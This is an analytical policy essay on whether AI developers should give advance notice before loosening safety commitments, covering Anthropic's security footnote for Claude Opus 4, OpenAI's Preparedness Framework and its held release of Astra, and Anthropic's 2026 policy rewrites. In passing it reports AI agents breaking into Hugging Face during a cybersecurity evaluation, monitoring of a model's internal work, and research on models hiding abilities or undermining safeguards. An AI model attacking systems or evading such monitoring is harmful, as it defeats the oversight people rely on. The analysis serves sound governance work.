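Greenblatt's basic objection was that a company should not quietly lower a standard at the last minute in order to meet it. On May 26, Owen Cotton-Barratt, another member of the forum, questioned whether this is always wrong. He argued that a developer that understood the risks well in advance would have no excuse, but one that did not might see them more clearly as the launch approached and rationally decide that a lower standard was enough. Since each company follows its own judgement under a voluntary policy, even an unbiased company would sometimes loosen its policy late.

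Cotton-Barratt accepted that biased judgement would produce the same pattern. He thought outsiders' difficulty in telling the two apart was a major reason to prefer something other than voluntary policies. But he did not want critics to act as though a stricter system already existed, partly because this might delay one. In his view, voluntary policies give less assurance than people commonly suppose and are valuable mainly because they show how a company currently thinks about the trade-offs.

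Greenblatt replied that much of the point of a safety policy is that people can comment on it in advance and press for a better one. If a company changes the policy at the last minute, people may not have time to understand the change and respond. He accepted that a reasonable company might sometimes do this, but thought people should regard it as somewhat bad by default, particularly without a satisfactory explanation. Anthropic had explained the change but not its timing.

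Cotton-Barratt was fairly sympathetic to this reply. He suggested that safety policies should describe how companies will update them, and that it might be good to specify a period for public comment before a change takes effect. He thought even a short period could have some value.

Cotton-Barratt is right that a late change can be honest, but his defence applies only if the developer learned something late. Anthropic's published reasons do not depend on any recent discovery. The company could have argued in October 2024 or March 2025 that jailbreaks were more likely than theft to lead to misuse. The need for ASL-3 was not a surprise either, since Anthropic had decided after launching its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to apply stronger protections to its next, most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. Anthropic may have learned more about the cost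 of guarding against insiders as it built those protections, but it did not give that as a reason.

A different weakness in Greenblatt's argument is that time to respond helps only if people notice the change. Obsolete's launch-day article about Anthropic retreating from its safety commitments cited the May 14 version but did not mention the narrower security standard, although the text had probably been online for eight days. Its author later agreed that the narrower standard was a more significant retreat than the one he had reported. The change might have gone unnoticed during a longer wait too, so a notice rule should require developers to announce a proposed loosening prominently and describe what it would newly permit.

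A notice period could address both men's concerns. A developer that learned something late could still loosen its policy, but it would have to wait while outsiders examined its reasons.

### What 30 days' notice would have done

If Anthropic had published version 2.2 on May 14 with 30 days' notice, the old standard would have stayed in force until June 13, 22 days after the launch. The effect on the launch would have depended on how good Anthropic's security was.

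If Anthropic already met the old standard, the notice period would not have delayed the launch planned for May 22, and outsiders would have had a month to comment on the new wording.

If Anthropic fell short, it might still have been able to launch on time. Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve interim measures that give the same level of assurance but are faster or simpler to put in place. If no such measure was available for a public model, Anthropic would have had to hold Opus 4 back for 22 days. It could still have released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that it judged to need only ASL-2.

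Postponing the launch alone would not have brought Anthropic into compliance, however, because the security standard applies to a model's weights for as long as the company stores them. If Anthropic cannot meet the standard or find an adequate interim measure, its policy requires it to delete the weights and pause the training of any model at least as capable. A company would be very reluctant to delete its best model because of a requirement due to expire in three weeks.

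A less drastic solution is to keep the weights on an isolated, single-purpose network, which is Anthropic's own example of an interim security measure. This would suit an unreleased model much better than one that has to answer requests from the public. If its security did fall short, Anthropic could have kept Opus 4 in isolated storage until June 13 and then launched it under the new terms. A notice rule that covers security standards should allow for this, or it will pressure developers to interpret the old text as generously as they can.

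A notice period of eight days or less would have changed nothing, because version 2.2 would still have been in force by May 22. With 30 days' notice, Anthropic could have avoided any delay by publishing the change by April 22. If it had included the new footnote in its March 31 revision of the policy, the notice period would have ended on April 30, about three weeks before the launch.

A later exchange suggests what readers might have found during the month. In November 2025, Habryka asked in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* whether the policy protected the weights from the cloud companies that host them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and Habryka argued that executives at Google, Microsoft or Amazon could give such a team physical access to the machines. By Habryka's account, Anthropic's deputy head of security replied that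 the May 14 change had dealt with the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders.

That answer makes sense only if people at other companies can count as insiders. Habryka and others he consulted had taken the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the broader reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, but he and others had expected 50 to 100. A respondent from Anthropic defended the broader reading, but doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. The respondent had understood a sophisticated insider to be someone with that access, although the footnote refers to access to the systems that process the weights. He asked around but was still unsure why Anthropic had worded it that way, and he said he would push for the next version to be clearer.

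Outside readers found an important ambiguity in the footnote, though they may not have found all of it within 30 days. Greenblatt questioned the phrase about systems nine days after the change took effect, but the argument about cloud companies came months later. For the break-even condition, the episode suggests that notice would have had a fair chance of improving the wording and a smaller chance of persuading Anthropic to keep the old standard.

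### Which pending models should be exempt

The counterfactual so far applies the old text to every launch before the effective date. A notice rule could instead make an exception for a pending model that had already reached a certain stage when the developer published the loosening. It could exempt the model from the wait, so that the weaker terms apply at once, or from the loosening, so that the old terms apply even after the effective date.

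The table applies these options to Opus 4, with a 30-day notice period starting on May 14.

| Rule | Terms for a launch on May 22 | Terms for a launch on June 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Models already in training skip the wait | New | New |
| Models already in training keep the old terms | Old | Old |
| Models already evaluated skip the wait | New if evaluation ended before May 14, otherwise old | New |
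| Models already evaluated keep the old terms | Old | Old if evaluation ended before May 14, otherwise new |
| No exemptions | Old | New |

Anthropic trained Opus 4 on public data from as late as March 2025, so the model was almost certainly in training before May 14. Exempting models already in training from the notice period would defeat the purpose of the rule, because any loosening prompted by an approaching launch concerns such a model. A developer could also keep a small training run open at all times and expand it into whichever model needed the exemption. The exemption would protect a developer that had spent heavily on a model before discovering that a requirement was impractical, but the developer's claim to that protection is weak, because it started training under the old terms and had no reason to expect easier ones.

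Keeping such models on the old terms would protect employees, customers and governments who expected the developer to honour the promises in force when it began work on them. A developer could get around this by training an old model a little further and calling the result a new one. The rule would also be hard to apply to security, because access controls cover staff and computer systems rather than single models. Keeping the old insider protections for Opus 4 indefinitely would have required Anthropic to maintain them wherever it stored or ran the model, even if it had good reasons to drop them.

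If models whose safety evaluation ended before a loosening was published kept the old terms, a developer could not learn that a model had crossed a threshold and then weaken the safeguards which that result requires. This would protect people who rely on the test results, but the developer could publish the loosening before it finished testing. If evaluated models could skip the notice period instead, the developer would have a reason to rush the tests and publish the loosening afterwards.

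This cut-off would be hard to apply, as Opus 4 shows. On launch day, Anthropic had ruled out ASL-4 but was still evaluating whether the model needed ASL-3. One could argue that the evaluation was complete, because Anthropic knew enough to choose its safeguards, or that it was unfinished. A developer would choose whichever answer suited it, so the rule would need to tie the cut-off to a specific recorded event, such as delivery of the evaluation report to the chief executive.

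If the old text binds every launch before the effective date, without exemptions, outsiders can check compliance by comparing the launch date with the effective date, both of which are public. They can also respond before the weaker terms apply to anything, and the developer has a definite date to plan around. The rule does not ensure that a model launches under the terms that applied when its training began.

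A developer could still give selected customers early access and postpone the official launch until after the effective date. The rule should therefore count any access from outside the company as a launch and apply security requirements to stored models too. A developer could also publish loosenings long before it needed them, so that the notice periods had ended by the time a model was ready. That would be less harmful because outsiders would see the proposals early, but having many unused permissions would make it hard to know which ones mattered.

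For a case like Opus 4, a notice rule with no exemptions seems best. Exempting the model from the wait would have let Anthropic launch it under the weaker standard on May 22, as it did. Exempting it from the loosening would have held it to the old standard permanently, even if the change was a justified correction. The drawback of having no exemptions is that a developer can get the weaker terms for the model that prompted the change by waiting, so the strength of the rule depends heavily on the length of the notice.

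A similar question arises in US building-permit law when a city changes its rules partway through a project. In most states, a builder secures the right to use the old rules (the right "vests") only after getting a permit and doing substantial work or spending substantial money in reliance on it. In *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), California's Supreme Court ruled against a developer that had spent heavily on preparing its land but had no building permit. Washington State instead applies the rules in force when the builder files a complete application. Its Supreme Court adopted a fixed date in *Hull v. Hunt* (1958), partly to avoid examining how each side had stalled or hurried.

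Money spent on training an AI model would resemble substantial reliance, and a finished evaluation report would resemble a complete application. Washington's approach is easier to copy because a filing date is easier to verify than a company's spending on one model. But it also encourages people to file early, and an evaluation cut-off could similarly encourage a developer to rush its tests.

Vesting protects builders from stricter rules that a public authority imposes after they have committed their money. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote the new rule itself, which was weaker than the one under which it had developed Opus 4. Builders normally have to wait for a relaxed building code to take effect before they can benefit from it, so the comparison does not support exempting a pending model from a notice period.

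## OpenAI's 2025 revision and the held launch of Astra in 2026

A notice period for Claude Opus 4 would have mattered mostly on launch day, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also restricts some models during development. OpenAI replaced the first version of the framework in April 2025, one day before launching two new models. In August 2026, the second version led OpenAI to hold back parts of its work on Astra, a model it had not yet released.

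### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

Outsiders knew that a revision was coming but not what it would contain. In a February 7 update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it planned to publish a new version later that year, with refined risk thresholds and mitigation strategies. It published the text 67 days later, in a document dated the same day, April 15. OpenAI had proposed and enacted the first version on a single day, December 18, 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The lack of notice mattered less then, because there was no older framework to weaken.

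OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for safeguards, but several of the changes loosened the company's commitments.

| Change in version 2 | Direction |
|---|---|
| Persuasion, such as political manipulation, leaves the framework | Loosening |
| Nuclear and radiological dangers move to a list of research topics, so OpenAI no longer has to measure them before each major release | Loosening |
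| Model autonomy splits up: self-improvement remains a tracked danger, while long-range autonomy and self-replication join the research list | Loosening for the parts that move |
| OpenAI may release a model with High capability if its safeguards are good enough | Loosening, at least in wording |
| OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to competitors | Loosening |
| Staff must write a separate report on the safeguards for a model that crosses a threshold | Tightening |
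| OpenAI commits to research on models that hide their abilities or undermine safeguards | Tightening |
| Automated tests cover every model, with deeper studies when the Safety Advisory Group wants them | Unclear |

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Under version 2, OpenAI can release a High model once its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. The two rules may be more similar than they sound, because the High rating describes what a model can do with its refusals largely removed. A High model with effective safeguards could still present only a moderate risk.

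OpenAI loosened the framework more clearly when it dropped persuasion. It argued that persuasion did not fit because the framework covers only severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It planned to address persuasion through its rules on political use and its investigations of misuse. Those measures may work, but they do not require OpenAI to rate a model's persuasive ability before release.

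Even the tightening is open to dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review on a public forum, calls the safeguard standard for High models "super vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. If the critic is right, the separate safeguards report makes OpenAI explain its reasoning more fully but doesn't set a firm standard for the safeguards to meet.

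### The launches that week

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on April 14, the day before it published version 2, and launched o3 and o4-mini on April 16, the day after. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the safety report published with their release, OpenAI described them as the first launch under version 2 and put both below the High threshold in every tracked category.

With 30 days' notice, version 1 would have stayed in force until May 15 and governed the launch of o3 and o4-mini. The main practical difference would probably have been that OpenAI had to rate them for persuasion. Neither was a High model, so they did not need the permission to release High models.

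OpenAI had little use for that permission in the following weeks either. In June 2025 it was still describing its models as approaching the High threshold for biology, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It first deployed a model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. A month's wait in spring 2025 would therefore have hindered the company very little, and critics could have objected to the removal of the persuasion category before it applied to a launch.

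### How OpenAI held and then released Astra

In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical, the threshold above High, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

Internal tests in early August 2026 raised the possibility that Astra had crossed this line. OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule this out, and announced that conclusion the next day.

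| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did | Work inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Says it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | Astra activities that fall short of stricter security controls stop |
| August 18 | Reports a two-week pause in some training and plans to revise the framework | The largest planned training run is on hold, and many Astra workloads are still paused |
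| August 28 | Restarts a large training run | New safety and security requirements for the run are in place |
| September 1 | Confirms the Critical rating and judges the safeguards sufficient for release | Some smaller experimental runs remain on hold |
| September 3 | Launches the model as GPT-6 Astra | Stricter controls on internal use continue |

OpenAI based the September rating on expert-led trials as well as automated tests. In the trials, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system, and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the model as the first the company had placed at this level.

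OpenAI launched Astra in stages. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported the start on September 3. A day later, Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reported that business customers and subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month were getting access. At first, OpenAI reserved the most advanced cybersecurity uses for a small group of testers.

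Outside access could begin even earlier, because OpenAI said on August 7 that it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model. A notice rule that counts any outside access as a launch would need an exception for safety testing. Otherwise, a developer would have a reason to keep independent testers away until its weaker terms took effect.

### Which text governed the launch

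Everything OpenAI published about the launch suggests that version 2 of its Preparedness Framework applied. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released on launch day, describes Astra as Critical "under our Preparedness Framework" and names no new version. OpenAI's September 1 definition of the threshold also matches the one in version 2 almost word for word.

OpenAI had not expected this. In version 2, it said that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical. That was a forecast rather than a promise, but it explains why version 2 doesn't list the safeguards for a Critical model, even though development must halt until OpenAI specifies adequate ones.

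Fortune (2026) described this as a commitment to pause development once a model reached the threshold. But by August 18, some Astra training and evaluations met the new security requirements and were running, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards.

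Version 2 is worded loosely enough that the partial pause on Astra does not show a breach, though a strict reader could argue that all work should have stopped. The halt lifts once OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, and OpenAI announced stricter controls on the same day as its first warning. OpenAI also did not confirm the Critical rating until September 1.

The same looseness could let OpenAI weaken its safeguards without giving notice, under a notice rule that applies only to changes in the framework's text. If OpenAI decides for itself which safeguards a Critical model needs, it could later decide that weaker ones are enough. One remedy would be to treat the first published set of Critical safeguards as part of the framework, so that weakening them would also require notice.

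### The revision that OpenAI promised

On August 18, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its new safeguards together across training and deployment. It intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed. The post did not include a draft or a date for the changes.

OpenAI appears not to have published the revised framework by early December. In late September, it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which offers early guidelines for the safety documents that should come before large training runs. The company's *Safety* page lists nine posts between October 7 and November 9. One announces an update to the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, but none announces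 a new Preparedness Framework. On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained the company's safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first organisations to examine its models' alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This outside scrutiny of how the safeguards perform is different from consultation on the wording of a new framework.

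Nothing published so far suggests that the revision will loosen OpenAI's commitments. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the whole rulebook, but the company described an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. The measures it announced in August all added requirements. If the revision also only adds requirements, a notice rule should let it take effect at once.

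A revision could also be stricter in some ways and weaker in others. If OpenAI replaced the halt with a list of required safeguards, the policy would be stricter in specifying what a Critical model needs, but it might be weaker because development could continue while staff put the safeguards in place. Reviewers would also have to decide whether to compare the new text with the old text or with OpenAI's current practice. Suppose version 2 requires unspecified monitoring, OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's work with tools, and the new version requires monitoring of only the riskiest work. The new version might be stricter than the old text and still permit less protection than Astra has today. Under a rule that compares only the texts, this change would count as a tightening and need no notice.

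### Why a notice rule has to cover training

The Critical safeguards apply during development, so they bind OpenAI even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company applied them to its own use of Astra and paused workloads that did not comply.

A dangerous model can do harm before launch, because a thief might steal it or the model might attack other systems from inside the company. Less capable models had already carried out such an attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI says Astra was not among them.

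If a notice rule covered only launches, a developer could weaken its training rules and restart a paused run the same day. The old rules would still apply to the launch, perhaps months later, but that would be too late to prevent a theft or an attack during training.

Deciding which pending models to exempt was difficult for Claude Opus 4, and it becomes harder when the rule covers training. In the same month, OpenAI was using Astra, preparing it for launch and holding back large runs for future versions, so it would be hard to say which of these was the pending model. The simplest answer is to apply the rule to activities instead of models. All training, testing, storage and internal use would have to follow the old text until the effective date and the new text from then on. A run that spanned that date would change terms partway through.

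Such a rule depends on dates that are internal to the developer. The public knows that a large run restarted on August 28 only because OpenAI disclosed it. A developer should therefore have to publish, by the end of the notice period, when it paused and restarted any work that the old text restricts. It could leave out the size and purpose of each run, which competitors would like to know.

### What the safeguards cost

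OpenAI reported three main burdens in August. It had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. Monitoring used extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, which is the computing used to run a model and produce output. Monitoring a task that used 1,000 hours of computing time, for example, would use about 200 more. The 20% is an average across tasks that vary a lot, not a share of all OpenAI's computing.

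OpenAI also wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure. It warned that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop users' legitimate work, including work on cyber defence.

OpenAI bore this burden because it was putting safeguards in place, not because it was waiting out a notice period before a weaker rule took effect. It would have borne the same burden under a framework it could change overnight, provided it chose to keep its promises.

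The Critical threshold explains only part of the delay. OpenAI said in September that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and gave staff time to strengthen the company's training systems. In August, however, it had told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident. Both accounts can be true, since rapid progress in the models had also made stronger protection more urgent, but they make it impossible to say how much of the delay came from the framework alone.

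A developer loses something from a notice period only if it would otherwise stop following the old rule. The loss is whatever it gives up by following that rule for the remaining days.

### A weaker requirement proposed on August 18

Suppose that on August 18 OpenAI had proposed a weaker Critical requirement that allowed it to train and release Astra without the new safeguards. It made no such proposal, but its actual dates can be used to estimate how long a notice period would have delayed the launch. With 30 days' notice, the weaker text would have taken effect on September 17, two weeks after the actual launch.

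OpenAI restarted a large run after 10 days and launched Astra after 16, with the old text still in force, so the notice would not have delayed the company by 30 days. A developer that satisfies the old requirement does not have to wait for the new one to take effect.

This can be put as a formula with three quantities, all counted in days from publication of the loosening:

- *N* is the length of the notice period.
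- *D* is the time until the developer satisfies the old requirement.
- *R* is the time until the work would have been ready to go ahead under the weaker one.

The delay caused by the notice is the smaller of *N* and *D*, minus *R*. If the result is negative, there is no delay.

For the large training run, *N* is 30, *D* is 10 and, if the run was ready to start, *R* is at most a few days. The notice would then have delayed the run by at most 10 days. For the launch, *D* is 16, so the delay was at most 16 days. If Astra would have been ready on August 25 under the weaker text, *R* would be 7 and the delay 9 days. These are upper limits, because OpenAI might have held the run for its own reasons even without the requirement.

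A 90-day notice would have produced the same delays, since OpenAI met the old requirement long before either period ended. The length of the notice matters more when a developer cannot comply. If OpenAI had needed until October 1 to build the safeguards, *D* would have been 44. A 30-day notice would then have delayed the launch by up to 30 days, because it could have gone ahead on September 17 under the weaker text. A 90-day notice would have delayed it by up to 44 days.

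Running costs, by contrast, continue throughout the notice period. If the weaker text had allowed OpenAI to stop monitoring, the company would still have had to keep paying for it until September 17, even after the launch. If monitoring uses 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, 30 days of monitoring uses as much as six days of that work, and 90 days uses as much as 18. A long notice is therefore cheap when the old rule requires something a developer can finish building, but costs more when the rule requires ongoing work.

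If the notice rule had covered only launches, OpenAI could have restarted the large run under the weaker terms on August 18, ten days earlier than it did and possibly before the new security requirements were in place. A launch-only rule would have protected the public from a badly guarded launch on September 3, but not from badly guarded training in August.

A notice period of 30 calendar days would also have given outsiders less than 30 days to judge the proposal properly, because OpenAI published its main evidence on Astra's abilities on September 1 and the full system card on September 3. Critics would have spent the first two weeks arguing about a weaker rule without knowing how dangerous the model was, and would have had two weeks left once they could read the card. OpenAI was still changing the card on September 9, when it expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests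 and added that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

A developer may have good reasons not to publish test results while it is still checking them, especially results about cyberattacks. It could instead show them in confidence, on the day it publishes a loosened commitment, to outside assessors such as the four organisations that OpenAI has since given access. If it cannot show them to anyone outside the company, the notice period should not begin until it can.

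## Anthropic's policy versions of 2026 and the restart problem

Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. OpenAI announced one revision of its framework that year and had not published it by early December. Anthropic's version 3.0 was a complete rewrite that dropped the company's central promise, and versions 3.1 to 3.4 adjusted the rewrite at intervals of 27 to 43 days. If Anthropic had been required to give 60 days' notice, it would have published each adjustment before the previous version took effect. The rule would have needed to specify whether an amendment restarts the notice period.

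### What version 3.0 gave up and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". This commitment did not depend on other developers' actions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced it with two lists for each capability threshold. One describes what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors. The other recommends measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

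The two lists differ most for dangerous models. If a model could help skilled teams develop new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that using or stealing it will not make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security near SL4, a high level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. For its own models of this kind, Anthropic plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more kinds of misuse and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It could fully follow its policy and still protect such a model less well than it thinks the industry should.

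Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained or it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay as needed to match their protections. Neither promise applies in a close race against even one careless competitor. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold.

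In return, version 3.0 introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap and the Risk Reports. It requires outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and is too heavily redacted for the public to meaningfully assess its conclusions. These additions did not depend on dropping the old promise. Anthropic describes a report it published in May 2025, under the old policy, as a forerunner of the Risk Reports. A notice rule that treats the tightening and loosening parts of a revision separately could therefore have let the new reports take effect at once while delaying the loosening.

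### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would give governments and other companies clear evidence to act on. By early 2026, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

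The company also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety, and said there were safeguards it might be unable to build alone. It quoted a RAND report's statement that stopping the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher standards to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's intent.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of models crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required protections ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do either while its competitors carried on. In his view, Anthropic rewrote the policy mainly to fix design flaws,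 not because of a sudden rise in danger or new pessimism about regulation.

Karnofsky wants people to judge each change on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening. "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons," he writes, but he objects to making every change hard. A notice period delays good and bad loosenings equally, but it gives people time to judge them as he asks.

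GovAI gave the rewrite qualified approval. It thought honesty about constraints was better than keeping commitments that Anthropic would not follow. It valued the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, but noted that Anthropic still largely reports on itself. It also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

Zvi Mowshowitz had preferred that Anthropic loosen its commitments openly rather than break them silently. He doubted the Risk Reports at first but had come to view them favorably by August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he credits the company with revealing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. One item concerned unmonitored, unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources.

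He views the thresholds less favourably. If a model technically crosses one but seems harmless, he expects the developer to rewrite the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He accepts that developers should sometimes loosen their rules on good evidence, but wants a much higher bar when they do so in response to a pending event. He argues that they should be willing to make some real sacrifice to honour a rule they now think is wrong. A notice period would set a minimum for that sacrifice by requiring them to follow the old rule for at least a set number of days.

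### What earlier publication could have changed

Karnofsky had pushed for the rewrite for about a year before it appeared. Anthropic's archive of Roadmap goals also includes a goal whose wording was set on February 19, five days before version 3.0 took effect. Anthropic could have given 30 days' notice without changing the effective date by publishing a draft on January 25.

Waiting after February 24 would probably also have put little burden on Anthropic, since neither the company nor Karnofsky mentioned a launch that needed the new text. However, one requirement in the old text was close to applying. On February 10, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds, but added that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Crossing it would have required the company to set out the main risks from models pursuing their own goals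 and explain how it had reduced them, and Anthropic was already writing reports of that kind. The more demanding requirements came with the higher thresholds, so a long notice period would have been a heavy burden only if a model had reached one of them during the wait.

Advance publication probably would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping the old promise. Its leaders had a year to consider the change, and Karnofsky expected people to be upset about it. Outside readers would have had a better chance of improving the details, as they soon did with the ambiguous AI research threshold. They might also have asked for a stronger role for the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Version 3.0 only required Anthropic to consult the Trust on the choice of outside reviewers, and 64 days later the company gave the Trust the power to approve them.

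A thorough expert review takes longer than spotting unclear wording. METR (2026) reviewed one part of Anthropic's first Risk Report and published its findings on May 8, 73 days after version 3.0 took effect. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report in response. A policy is shorter and less technical than a Risk Report, and Anthropic asks its outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. Still, a month may be long enough to check the wording of a loosening but too short to check the evidence for it.

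### The four revisions that followed

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists 14 changes made after version 3.0, not counting style and formatting edits. The classifications in the table come from comparing the texts, and some differ from Anthropic's own descriptions.

| Version and date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, April 2 | Redefines the AI research threshold | Unclear |
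| 3.1 | Changes how Anthropic uses internal feedback on Risk Reports | Slight loosening |
| 3.1 | States that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it | Neutral |
| 3.2, April 29 | Lets the Trust request an outside review | Tightening |
| 3.2 | Requires the Trust's approval of outside reviewers | Tightening |
| 3.2 | Requires regular briefings for the Trust | Tightening |
| 3.3, May 26 | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
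| 3.3 | Changes when Anthropic must analyse a single model between Risk Reports | Mostly loosening |
| 3.3 | Changes some terms | Neutral |
| 3.4, July 8 | Narrows the AI research threshold | Loosening |
| 3.4 | Lets Anthropic limit unredacted reports to 200 employees | Loosening |
| 3.4 | Lets reports describe models as of up to 30 days earlier | Loosening |
| 3.4 | Requires Anthropic to disclose redactions | Tightening |
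| 3.4 | Lets several outside reviewers divide a report | Unclear |

The AI research threshold changed twice. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the threshold was met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress ran at double the rate expected without significant help from AI and automated research was plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

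Anthropic illustrates a doubled rate of progress with compute and algorithms. If the computing power used for training triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3, or ninefold. Doubling that rate fits two years' gains into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, so a reader who had taken version 3.0 to be about productivity would see version 3.1 as a loosening.

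Version 3.4 added a second comparison, which requires progress to also be twice as fast as the fastest pace Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without significant AI help. Suppose, hypothetically, that the company would expect a ninefold yearly gain without AI but once sustained a twelvefold one. An 81-fold gain would meet the comparison in version 3.1, but version 3.4 would require a 144-fold gain.

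Version 3.1 also required only that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, whereas in version 3.4 this has to seem likely. On the text alone, this is a loosening, because the new wording covers only some of the acceleration that the old wording covered.

The weapons threshold is harder to classify because Anthropic loosened one part of it and tightened another. Before version 3.3, it covered models that could significantly help groups such as a moderately resourced team with expert support make a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. It now covers models that can substitute for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, but the weapon only has to threaten harm comparable to COVID-19. Mowshowitz considers this substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at it. A model that made many teams somewhat more capable without replacing a specialist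 might no longer meet the threshold.

Version 3.3 also changed when Anthropic must publish an analysis between Risk Reports. Originally, it had to do so when it released a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report. Anthropic now compares the new model with every model whose relevant risks it has analysed publicly, including in a system card. This avoids duplicate work, but it also means the company has to publish an analysis less often.

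In version 3.0, Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would give feedback on each Risk Report. In version 3.4, it promises to solicit comprehensive internal feedback but does not mention separate reviewers. This change was easy to miss. It probably came in version 3.1, whose changelog entry mentions internal feedback, but the entry for that version on Anthropic's policy page does not. A notice rule should require the developer to publish a complete list of changes and a marked-up text.

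### The threshold that Anthropic met in November

Anthropic seems to have published no policy version after 3.4. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the changes since the previous report in one section. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, checked the policy page in mid-November and found no entry dated later than that report.

The policy became more important on November 10, when Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the AI research threshold. It based this on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain about this. Both statements can be true, because the threshold can depend on expected progress across models.

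Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy just before its stock market listing. Applying a threshold does not loosen the policy, so a notice rule would not have delayed this step. Anthropic had loosened the policy in February, when it removed the promise that might have forced it to slow down at this point. The remaining measures are company plans, such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats. In its filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

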